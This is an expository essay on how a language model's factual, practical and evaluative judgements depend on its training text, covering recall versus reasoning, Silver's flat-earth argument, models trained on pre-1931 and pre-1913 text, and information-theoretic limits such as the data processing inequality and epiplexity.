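# Sources of a language model's judgement beyond human-written text

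## How a language model comes to make judgements

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train the models on a corpus, an enormous body of mostly human-written text that includes books, encyclopaedias, scientific papers, forum threads and program code. Further training turns them into systems that answer questions, write software and grade other systems' work.

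Judgement here means assessing which of several answers, steps or actions is true or better. A language model's judgement comes largely from the people who wrote its training text, but developers now also train models on signals other than text, such as whether a program passes its tests. Models can also act, observe the result and compare options before they answer. How far any of this reduces the text's influence depends a good deal on the kind of judgement.

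### Three questions about one program

A programmer might give a model a small program that should return the largest number in a list, and ask about it. The program sets a variable called `best` to 0, then goes through the list and overwrites `best` whenever a number is larger. It returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but for the list −4, −1 it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

"Is the program correct?" calls for a factual judgement, about what is the case. The list −4, −1 shows that it is not. "Which repair should I try first?" calls for a practical judgement, about what will achieve a given end. The programmer could start `best` at the first number in the list, start it at minus infinity, or replace the whole program with the language's built-in maximum function. Given an empty list, the first repair crashes and the second returns minus infinity, and which is worse depends on what the rest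 of the software can handle. "Is this good code?" calls for an evaluative judgement, about what is worth doing or well done. Somebody could agree that the repaired program works and still complain that it reinvents a function most languages already have.

Once the goal is fixed, a practical question becomes mostly a factual question about how to reach it. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes use of this. Part of the benchmark gives a model a broken program, its error message and two candidate repairs, and the right choice is the repair that passes the tests. The benchmark leaves out code quality, which the paper describes as closely tied to human preference.

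In practice, work that is correct isn't always good. The best evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, which measures what AI agents can do, took patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects with tests to decide whether a patch works. Four maintainers of those projects reviewed 296 of the AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their own decisions. That noise was large, as the same maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged. Some rejections were about style and project standards, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the issue, so part of the gap between passing the tests and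 being accepted comes from errors the tests missed. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### Learning to predict

Software first chops text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During the first stage of training, the model sees the beginning of a text from the corpus and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, uses the example "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Say the model gives "Neil" a probability of 0.60, and the corpus does continue with "Neil". The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.51, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) slightly so that the penalty shrinks. If the probability rises to 0.62, the penalty falls to 0.48. For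 a whole text the penalty is the sum over its tokens,

L = − Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*),

and training consists of making L smaller over the entire corpus.

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the text is true. Shanahan compares the Moon sentence with "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which a good model continues with "the Shire". The penalty works the same way for both, even though one is about the world and the other is about a novel. He concludes that the bare model "is not in the business of making judgements". That seems right as a description of the training objective. But in the thinner sense of judgement, a model that gives "No" more probability than "Yes" after a question has somehow assessed the answers, and how it reached that assessment is an empirical question.

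A model with no training beyond this stage is called a base model. It continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the `best` program and the words "Is this correct?", it may produce a forum reply, a second exam question, or a teacher's mark, because text on web pages continues in all of those ways.

### From predictor to assistant

Post-training is everything developers do to the base model. One part is fine-tuning on example answers. A person might write a question about the `best` program and a good reply, such as "No. If every number in the list is negative, it returns 0." Training uses the same penalty as before but counts it only over the tokens of the reply. The model is still learning to imitate text, but now from a small, carefully chosen set. After many thousands of such pairs, it answers questions with similar replies.

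Reinforcement learning does without the model reply. The model produces an answer of its own, something scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the usual notation, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, follows, *s* is the situation (here the program and the question), *a* the action (here the answer), *r* the reward, which is the score, and π the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model already is such a rule. The simplest update is

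θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the weights, η is a step size and *b* is a baseline, typically the average reward so far.

Suppose the policy answers the question about `best` with "No", the right verdict, with probability 0.3 and "Yes" with probability 0.7. The reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so the average reward is 0.3. If the model says "No", its reward is 0.7 above the average, and the update makes "No" more likely. In a toy version with one adjustable number (the log-odds of "No") and a step size of 1, the probability of "No" rises from 0.30 to 0.41. If the model says "Yes", its reward is 0.3 below the average, and the update makes "Yes" less likely, which raises the probability of "No" to 0.32. The update needs a reward, but the equation is the same whether a person or something else supplies it, and nobody has to write the right answer.

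### Repeating an answer and evaluating it

On the default account, a model's three judgements about the `best` program all come from the human-written text it was trained on. Starting a maximum at zero is a common beginner's mistake, and people on forums point out that it fails when every number is negative, recommend starting from the first element, and complain about beginners who ignore the built-in function. A model that learned to continue such threads will produce all three judgements because people wrote them.

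Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, explains the mechanism concisely in an essay on how language models give truthful answers. He wrote it in the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, calls it "quick takes", and reports no new experiments. He suspects that when a model answers at once, it usually gives an answer because that answer appeared in human texts, such as Wikipedia, that training had given extra weight. When he asks GPT-3.5 whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, it correctly says no, and he is confident that it did not go through the proof first. It might offer supporting arguments if asked, but they would come too late to have caused the answer.

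Evans doesn't think this means the model only repeats what people have written. It draws on many human answers at once and gives more weight to the kinds of source that tend to be accurate. This is somewhat like averaging many forecasts, which gives a better forecast than most of the forecasters do. Like any such average, the model's answer will be wrong if nearly everyone who wrote on the subject was wrong in the same direction.

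The process changes when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought. For the `best` program, it might write that `best` starts at 0, that −4 is not larger than 0, that −1 isn't either, that the program therefore returns 0, and that 0 is not in the list. The verdict now plausibly follows from the steps, and the same steps would work on a program nobody has posted. Evans claims only that the reasoning is "more likely" to cause the answer, since models sometimes write reasoning that supports one answer and then give another. He also accepts that an immediate answer can involve some evaluation, because models solve simple arithmetic problems they have never seen, which they could not do purely by a vote among remembered texts.

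A model repeats an answer when it gives that answer because the corpus did, and evaluates an answer when the features of the case determine the result. Either process can produce a correct answer, so accuracy on familiar questions is weak evidence of which one occurred. A better test changes the case so that it still looks familiar but has a different right answer.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on thirty well-known riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, three days after Friday, so there is no trick. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred adults got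 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered ones. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle to see whether it could recite the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

This is direct evidence of repetition, with two qualifications. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that it may be reasonable to assume that text shaped like a riddle contains a trick, although answering on that assumption still isn't examining the question. Also, no model had extended reasoning switched on, so the result applies to quick answers. Even then the models varied, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the large majority of altered riddles without looking for a trick.

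Other evidence puts recall lower. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) edited the numbers in problems and counted how often models still gave the old answer. Without a written chain of reasoning, they did so around 30% of the time. When they could reason through the edited problem, the share fell, often below 25% for smaller models and below 20% for the largest. These figures limit how much of the models' performance is recall, but they don't show that the rest is good reasoning, because a model that avoids the old answer may still get the new one wrong.

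Models also draw on their training text when they reason. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which of 5 million training documents had most raised the probability of a model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones per model. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answers to factual questions 55% of the time for the smaller of two models and 30% of the time for the larger, compared with 7.4% and zero for the mathematical questions. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers tended to show a method, such as a snippet of JavaScript that calculates the slope of a line. The study used only a sample of the training data and easy mathematics, so the result may not hold for harder reasoning. Still, it suggests that a model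 working its way to an answer uses procedures from human writing, even when it doesn't get the answer there.

The line between recall and reasoning is also not sharp. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) places comprehension between word-for-word memory and reasoning. At this level, a model can handle a change of wording but still relies on which words it has learned to expect together. Reasoning can help a model recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding the phrase "think step-by-step" raised one model's scores by a little over one percent on two sets of trivia questions, which test recall rather than deduction.

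Models that reason at length tend to judge programs more accurately than models that answer immediately. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge them in a single word, without reasoning. The verdicts scored between 57% and 74% for agreement with the tests, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The models accepted too many programs in some cases and too few in others. On one benchmark Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of its own programs when 40% passed the tests, while on another gpt-oss-20b accepted 45% when 80% passed. Jiang and colleagues compared 26 models as judges of code and found that those that reason at length did clearly better, though swapping the order of the two candidates could still change accuracy substantially. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that worked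 examples and scoring guides helped models judge without reasoning, but not enough to match judging with reasoning. Models that reason at length have usually also had more reinforcement learning, so comparisons between different models can't show that the written reasoning alone accounts for the improvement.

### What else could shape a judgement

A language model's judgement might come from four sources beyond the corpus. Inductive bias is whatever in the network and its training procedure makes the model favour one generalisation over another when both fit the data. A verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts or rejects the model's output, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. Environment feedback is what follows when the model acts or makes a prediction, such as a program's output, a simulator's result, an instrument's reading or the actual course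 of events. Inference-time search generates and compares many candidate answers while the model is in use, without changing its weights.

Human preference ratings are not a source of judgement beyond human-written text, although they too reach the model through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers, and the reward reflects their preferences. Shanahan imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half detests. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with extravagant praise or with an obscenity. After training on ratings from people told to favour neutrality, it would complete the sentence with "a well-known politician". Shanahan thinks the result is still a model of human language, slightly skewed, and much like what one would get by adding a large amount of text by the raters to the corpus.

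Ratings can override the corpus. A rater who notices the trouble with negative numbers will mark down "Yes, this looks correct", however many forum posters agree with it, but one who doesn't will mark it up.

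## What it means for judgement to depend on the training text

When a human rater overrules a view expressed in forum posts in the training text, the rating still conveys a person's opinion. Whether it makes the model less dependent on human writing depends on the meaning of "dependent". The word could mean that a different training text would have changed the model's judgement, that the information behind the judgement came from the training text, or that nothing could correct the judgement if the training text were wrong.

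### Three senses of dependence

A model's judgement has counterfactual dependence on the training corpus if some other corpus would have changed it, with everything else (the network, the later training, the tools and the prompt) held fixed. The direct test is to train a second model on a different corpus and ask it the same question. Doing this for each question would cost far too much with a large model, so researchers instead estimate the influence of particular documents, as Ruis and colleagues did.

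The definition is useful only if it specifies the alternative corpus, C′. If C′ can be any text, every judgement depends on the training text, because a model trained on random letters couldn't read the question. A more useful comparison changes only the texts relevant to the judgement. For the `best` program, that might mean rewriting every forum thread about starting a maximum at zero so that the posters approve of it.

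Informational dependence concerns where the information that settles a question came from. A question with two equally likely answers takes one bit to settle. To find the source of that bit, we can keep the corpus the same, change the fact, and see whether the model's answer changes with it. Suppose a programmer gives a model a compiled program that it can run but not read, and the program returns either 0 or −1 for the list −4, −1. Without running the program, the model can only guess which. If it runs the program and reports the result, its answer will match the output in both cases although the corpus is the same, so the bit came from the run.

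Information doesn't always divide into shares. Imagine a machine with a lamp that glows red or green, and a manual in the corpus that says either "red means on" or "red means off". If all the possibilities are equally likely, the lamp's colour alone gives no hint whether the machine is on, and neither does the manual alone, but together they settle it. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; X) is the number of bits that X carries about Y. With Y for the machine's state, M for the manual and L for the lamp,

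I(Y; M) = 0, I(Y; L) = 0, I(Y; M and L) = 1.

Much of what a model works out from an observation also depends on its training text, because the model needs what it learned from the text to interpret the observation. Such conclusions can't be divided into a percentage that came from the text and a percentage that came from the observation.

Correctability is a source's ability to overturn a false consensus in the corpus. One could test for it by rewriting the corpus so that every author gives the same wrong answer, leaving the rest of the system unchanged, and checking whether the system still reaches the right answer. This test also changes the corpus, but it requires the judgement to be true, not just to stay the same.

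Even in ordinary cases, a judgement can depend on the training text in one of the three senses but not in another. A model that runs the `best` program on −4, −1 and sees that it returns 0 depends counterfactually on the corpus, since it couldn't have run anything without any text about programming. But the information that decided its judgement came from the run, which would have exposed the fault even if every forum poster had approved of the code.

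Conversely, a judgement can get all its information from the training text without depending on it counterfactually. For example, a coding agent might remember from a library's documentation that a function returns a sorted list, and say so. If the documentation hadn't mentioned the order, the agent would have run the function and given the same answer.

Judgement that is independent of the training text isn't necessarily good, either. If a model always preferred whichever of two repairs it saw first, no matter what corpus it was trained on, its judgements wouldn't depend on anything people wrote. They would still be wrong about half the time, and nothing in the corpus could correct them.

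### A language model in a flat-earth society

The best-known argument that text alone cannot correct itself comes from David Silver, who played a large part in building the Go program AlphaGo. He left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, reported. In an interview with WIRED in April 2026, Silver imagined a language model from a society that believes the Earth is flat. Without contact with the world, he argued, the model would go on holding the same belief. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these premises:

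1. Everyone who wrote the corpus believed that the Earth is flat.
2. Training on the corpus makes the model reproduce its authors' beliefs.
3. People from the same society rate the model's answers, and they reward the ones they agree with.
4. Nothing else that reaches the model bears on the shape of the Earth.

It follows that the model will call the Earth flat however capable it becomes, unless it can make observations of its own.

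Silver and Sutton (2025) had already made a historical version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which makes the case for systems that learn mainly by acting. They suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each explanation by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without that kind of contact with the world, they write, a system becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

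The premise about raters is hard to dispute. Kahn gives a good parallel from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators on the second game thought the program's 37th move was a mistake, but it later proved key to winning. If experts had been rating moves one at a time, they might well have trained the program not to play it. Raters in a society that believed the Earth was flat would likewise train a model not to say "The Earth is round".

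Text written by people who believe the Earth is flat can still contain evidence that it is round. A chronicler may record that the shadow crossing the Moon in an eclipse had a curved edge, and a sailor may note that a departing ship's hull drops out of sight before its mast. An astronomer's tables may give the heights of stars as seen from different cities.

Star heights are the clearest case, because one can calculate what each theory predicts. On a globe, the angle of the Pole Star above the horizon is very nearly the observer's latitude, so it falls by one degree for about every 111 kilometres travelled south. On a flat Earth, with the star at height *h* above the pole, an observer at distance *x* from the pole would see it at an angle of arctan(*h*/*x*). One measurement can't separate the two theories. If the star stands at 45° from a city 5,000 kilometres from the pole, a flat-earther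 can match that by setting *h* to 5,000 kilometres. A table with two more entries is enough to separate them. At 6,700 kilometres from the pole, the star would be 30° up on a globe and about 37° up on a flat Earth, and at 10,000 kilometres it would be on the horizon on a globe but still 27° up on a flat Earth. A flat-earther could save the theory by supposing that light bends in just the right way. A preference for simpler theories counts against that move, and this preference is one of the inductive biases a learner may bring to the data.

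Aristotle reasoned this way when he argued for a round Earth from the curved edge of its shadow in lunar eclipses and from the way the visible stars change as a traveller goes north or south. He could have worked from written reports of both.

So a corpus can contain the information that refutes a falsehood even if every author in it asserts that falsehood. A model that worked out the Earth's shape from old star tables would be informationally dependent on the corpus, but its judgement would still be correctable. Its information about the world would be second-hand, from people who had looked at the sky and recorded what they saw.

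Much of Silver's argument still holds, because a model might not work out that the Earth is round. A network that represented a round Earth might predict the numbers in a star table better, and training would favour it for that. But in this corpus, the next word after "The shape of the Earth is" is always "flat", so training would also favour predicting "flat". The same training could produce a model that predicts star heights correctly but still answers that the Earth is flat.

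Some evidence suggests that what a network registers can differ from what its text expresses. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. They gave it descriptions of real historical events, invented ones, and real events with an invented detail, such as a poet who passes the imperial examination and then presents the art of flying. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average training penalty per token, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. It averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures.

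The model's written expressions of doubt didn't follow this difference. Phrases such as "does not know" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, probably because ministers in the old texts often claim ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. Chen and colleagues call the result on expressed doubt only suggestive, because they measured it at seven stages of a single training run. Parts of the real events occur in the corpus many times and parts of the invented ones never do, so the perplexity result may reflect what people wrote about rather than what happened, and perplexity might not distinguish a popular legend from a real battle.

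Silver and Sutton could also reply that their argument is about methods of thought as well as facts. Inferring from the heights of stars that the Earth is a globe takes some geometry and the idea that a measurement can outweigh what everybody says. If models learn their procedures from human writing, as Ruis and colleagues' results suggest, a model trained on the observations without the geometry might be unable to use them. For some questions even the observations are missing. Nobody in 1726 had measured the spectrum of light from a hot body, one of the results that led to quantum theory, so a model could not have learned it from the books of that year.

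The thought experiment is therefore persuasive about assertions. If all the authors agree on a falsehood, a model that answers by drawing on their assertions will repeat it, and so will a model trained on the same people's ratings. The conclusion doesn't follow for recorded observations. Whether a model can use them to correct the falsehood depends on what people happened to write down, whether the corpus also contains methods for drawing conclusions from it, and whether anything leads the model to apply those methods when the result contradicts the majority.

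### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can actually change the corpus by training on historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained talkie-1930, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. This setup is close to the definition of counterfactual dependence, in which everything except the corpus C is fixed.

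On average, talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests. About half of the gap disappears when the researchers leave out questions that would make no sense to somebody in 1930, and the two perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The two corpora differ in subject matter as well as date, according to the project's documentation from talkie-lm. The old text also contains more errors, because software transcribed it from scanned pages. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text transcribed this way reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation, and that simple cleaning raised the figure to 70%. The comparison between talkie and its twin therefore shows that the corpus matters, but not how much of the difference comes from the ninety-odd years between the two sets of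 text.

In the Python test, the researchers gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs and asked them to write short programs in Python, which was invented decades after that text was written. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed (pass@100). The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. Each of their correct solutions was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For the most interesting one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

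Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which seems reasonable but generous. With 100 attempts, a model that gets a problem right one time in fifty will solve it at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The tests pick out the right attempt, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could tell its good program from its bad ones. The experiment does show that a model can do something useful with information absent from its corpus. The prompt supplied the rules of Python, and the model applied habits of reading and pattern-finding it had learned from text written before programmable computers existed.

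Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a testable version of the flat-earth question. Physicists in 1911 accepted Newton's theory of gravity, which is wrong in some cases, and some of the evidence against it was already in print. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain.

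Talkie can't be used for this test because its corpus runs to the end of 1930 and so includes fifteen years of writing about general relativity. Levine and colleagues propose later targets for it, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for xerography. TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, is a better candidate for Hassabis's question. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, as described in *A Language Model from 1913*. They mention the Einstein test as a reason for wanting such models but don't report trying it. Levine and colleagues don't report testing their own targets either.

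A failure by TypewriterLM would mean little. It answered 43% of an easier set of school science questions correctly and 28% of a harder set, where random guessing among four options would get about 25%. Library books make up almost 98% of its corpus, and scientific papers make up 0.13%. The corpus is also entirely in English, while Einstein published his early work on relativity in German. More training text would help. Levine and colleagues estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, which they think is enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems people now use for research.

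A success would be more exciting but harder to trust, because later facts leak into old corpora. Facts about Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws leaked into an earlier version of talkie, and facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into the current one. This happens because some documents are misdated and some old books have modern introductions. Luo and colleagues filtered their corpus heavily, but TypewriterLM still picked up the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals that the library had catalogued under the year their series began.

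The measured rates of leakage are low. When Luo and colleagues asked models about events after their cutoff dates, no model got more than 0.9% right, or 0.1% when the answer had to include the year. But the best version of TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events before 1913 that it might have known, so the low rates partly reflect poor recall. Even a small leak is serious for a discovery test, because one stray encyclopaedia article could contain the answer.

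Modern knowledge can also enter after the first stage of training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers while teaching talkie to follow instructions, and an early version ended up writing in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers built from words in the historical source passage and a short list of function words. Experimenters can also add modern knowledge when they select among a model's answers. Someone who reads 1,000 attempts and picks the one most like Einstein's theory has supplied up to log₂ 1,000, or about ten, bits of hindsight. A convincing test would have the model choose its own best theory and defend it with evidence available at the time.

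The firmest result from these models so far is a more modest one about wording. Luo and colleagues took a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, kept only the scenes that would have made sense before 1800, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in older prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. If the rewriting preserved the difficulty, as intended, the models' judgements about cooking and fishing depend partly on whether the wording resembles their training text.

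### The novelty horizon

Some researchers think that no experiment of this kind could succeed. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue that training sets a boundary on what a model can do. They define this boundary by the latest date in the training data, the range of examples in the data, and the conditional probabilities the model has learned. A task lies beyond the boundary if it requires going outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't encode, or information from after the latest date. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, so the convex hull of the numbers 2 and 5 is everything from 2 to 5.

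Kimuya and colleagues used an electrical circuit in which diodes limit the voltage during a short circuit. They had a language model write scripts to generate measurements from this circuit, first with only basic details and then with the full experimental procedure, and compared the output with real measurements. The generated voltage, current and resistance agreed with Ohm's law to within 10⁻¹⁶ ohms, as if the script had calculated one from the others, whereas the real measurements deviated from it by several thousandths of an ohm. Even with the full procedure, the generated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, outside the range where the diodes take effect. They conclude that the horizon is "a structural boundary inherent to the autoregressive architecture", meaning that it affects any model that produces text one token at a time.

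The experiment gives a good reason not to accept invented data just because they look plausible. It is weaker evidence of a limit on what the model can do. Neither a person nor a machine can write down the noise of a particular sensor without reading it, and a programmer could fix the suspiciously perfect agreement by adding separate noise to each quantity. The wrong voltage range is a more interesting failure, but textbooks explain how diodes behave, so it looks like a mistake about something the model could have got right.

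The argument assumes that a model can only interpolate, meaning that everything it learns is a blend of its examples. It isn't obvious what a blend of texts would be. Suppose each text is coded as a long row of zeros and ones, with a 1 marking which token stands in each position. The average of two different rows always contains a fraction, so a new text is never an average of old ones. By that standard, every new sentence lies outside the convex hull of the training text (the set of all its weighted averages), and language models write such sentences routinely. Another coding would put the boundary elsewhere, so the argument needs a reason for choosing one coding over another.

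Even where the hull is clear, being outside it doesn't determine whether a learner will fail. Suppose two learners have seen each number from 1 to 10 paired with its double, and are then given 1,000, which is well outside the hull. The one that has learned to double the number will answer 2,000, and the one that copies the nearest example will answer 20. Both fit the training data perfectly, and their answers differ because of their inductive biases.

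The condition about causal reasoning has a similar gap. A model's learned probabilities cover every possible prompt, including ones unlike anything in the corpus, so by definition the model can't do what those probabilities don't encode. This implies a limit only if the probabilities encode nothing beyond patterns already present in the text, which is the point in dispute.

The condition about dates holds as long as the model receives no new information. Talkie wrote working Python because the prompt supplied examples of it, and a model connected to a voltmeter could report the real voltages. Without such input, no computation on a corpus can increase the information the corpus carries about the world. This limit follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality and doesn't depend on interpolation. It means a model can't learn a sensor's noise from a textbook, but it could still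 infer the shape of the Earth from a table of star heights.

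## Whether computation alone can add knowledge

If no computation on a corpus can increase the information that the corpus carries about the world, it is tempting to conclude that a language model can't know anything its authors didn't. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A trained model is the product of a corpus, a training procedure and some random numbers.
2. The random numbers have nothing to do with the world, and the procedure contains next to nothing about it.
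3. So whatever the model outputs about the world comes from processing the corpus.
4. Processing can't increase information.
5. So the model can add nothing to what people have already written.

Steps 1 to 3 are roughly true of a model with no tools and no outside feedback, and a theorem supports step 4. The last step is flawed because it equates knowledge with information. A program that learned Go from little more than the game's rules shows how much a computation can produce from a very small input.

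### The data processing inequality

Suppose X is some fact about the world, Y is a text about it, and Z is what a model produces from the text. If Z depends on X only through Y, which information theorists write as X → Y → Z, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

In words, Z carries no more information about X than Y does. The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together carry about X splits up in two ways,

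I(X; Y and Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z),

where I(X; Z | Y) is what Z adds for somebody who already has Y. That term is zero, because Z has no other route to X. The term I(X; Y | Z) can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y).

For example, a harbour clerk might record whether a ship arrived on a certain day and get it wrong one time in ten. If the ship was as likely to arrive as not, the record carries 0.53 bits of information about the arrival. If a copyist also makes a mistake one time in ten, the copy is wrong 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. Someone who has only the copy cannot recover the lost information by reasoning about it.

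The inequality compares the output with everything in Y, not with any one author. If three clerks had kept separate records, each independently wrong one time in ten, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. A model can therefore be more accurate than every person who wrote its corpus. The inequality also stops applying once information about X can reach Z without passing through Y, for instance when the model reads a thermometer.

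A more important gap concerns questions with only one possible answer. Information theory measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty, assuming a reasoner who instantly draws every logical conclusion. This ideal reasoner was never uncertain about the factors of 8,051, because the number necessarily equals 83 × 97, so both sides of the inequality are zero. Yet a person who works out the factors has learned something, and with a 600-digit number it might be something nobody could work out in a lifetime.

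### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They point out that the other standard measure of information, Kolmogorov complexity, has the same problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A program that learns chess by playing against itself can be short, so by this measure the megabytes of weights it produces contain hardly any information. Finzi and colleagues think the measure plainly misses what matters here, because it assumes unlimited computation.

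Their alternative measures data relative to an observer who can compute only for a limited time T. Imagine sending somebody a dataset in two parts. You send a program P that assigns a probability to each possible dataset, and then whatever extra bits the receiver needs to pick out the actual one. A longer program may predict better and so leave fewer bits to send. The best program, P*, is the one that makes the total shortest among all programs that run within the time limit:

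P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the data that might occur. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program, S_T(X) = |P*|, the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures the structure this observer can extract. They call the rest, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

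A million coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every sequence the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short secret key into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin flips. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the ordinary entropy stays at 256 bits, since the whole string follows from the key. But Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy of such a string is close to its full length for an observer with realistic limits on computing time, so the program has created information in this sense.

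It has created only apparent randomness. The same theorem shows that the string's epiplexity stays close to zero, so it proves that computation can make things harder to predict, but not that computation can create knowledge. The proofs about structure are weaker. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which they describe as very modest. The case that computation can create a lot of structure rests on their experiments.

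Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve, the record of how the training penalty falls. The simpler estimate is

|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(Zᵢ)),

where Zᵢ is the *i*-th batch of training data, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_final is the finished network. This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Say five batches of 1,000 tokens cost the network 8, 5, 4, 3.5 and 3 bits per token when it first meets them, and the finished network would need 3 bits per token for all of them. The excess is 5, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 bits per token, which comes to 8,500 bits in total. On random data the curve never falls, so the area is zero. On a very simple pattern it falls almost at once, so the area is small.

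This estimate relies on a heuristic argument. A stricter method trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and adds up the gaps between their predictions. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a value several times smaller, but both methods tend to rank datasets in the same order. The comparisons between datasets are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

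The clearest experiment uses cellular automata. Each starts with a row of 64 black or white cells and has a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. Finzi and colleagues applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, the loss didn't fall at all, and the result looked like pure noise. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model that learns how they behave can predict the last row without working through every step. The three programs are nearly identical in length and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54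 gave the models much to learn.

In classical information theory, the order in which one learns things does not affect the total information. An experiment by Finzi and colleagues challenges this result. They trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. The second format was harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had seen the board first did as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side had the stronger position.

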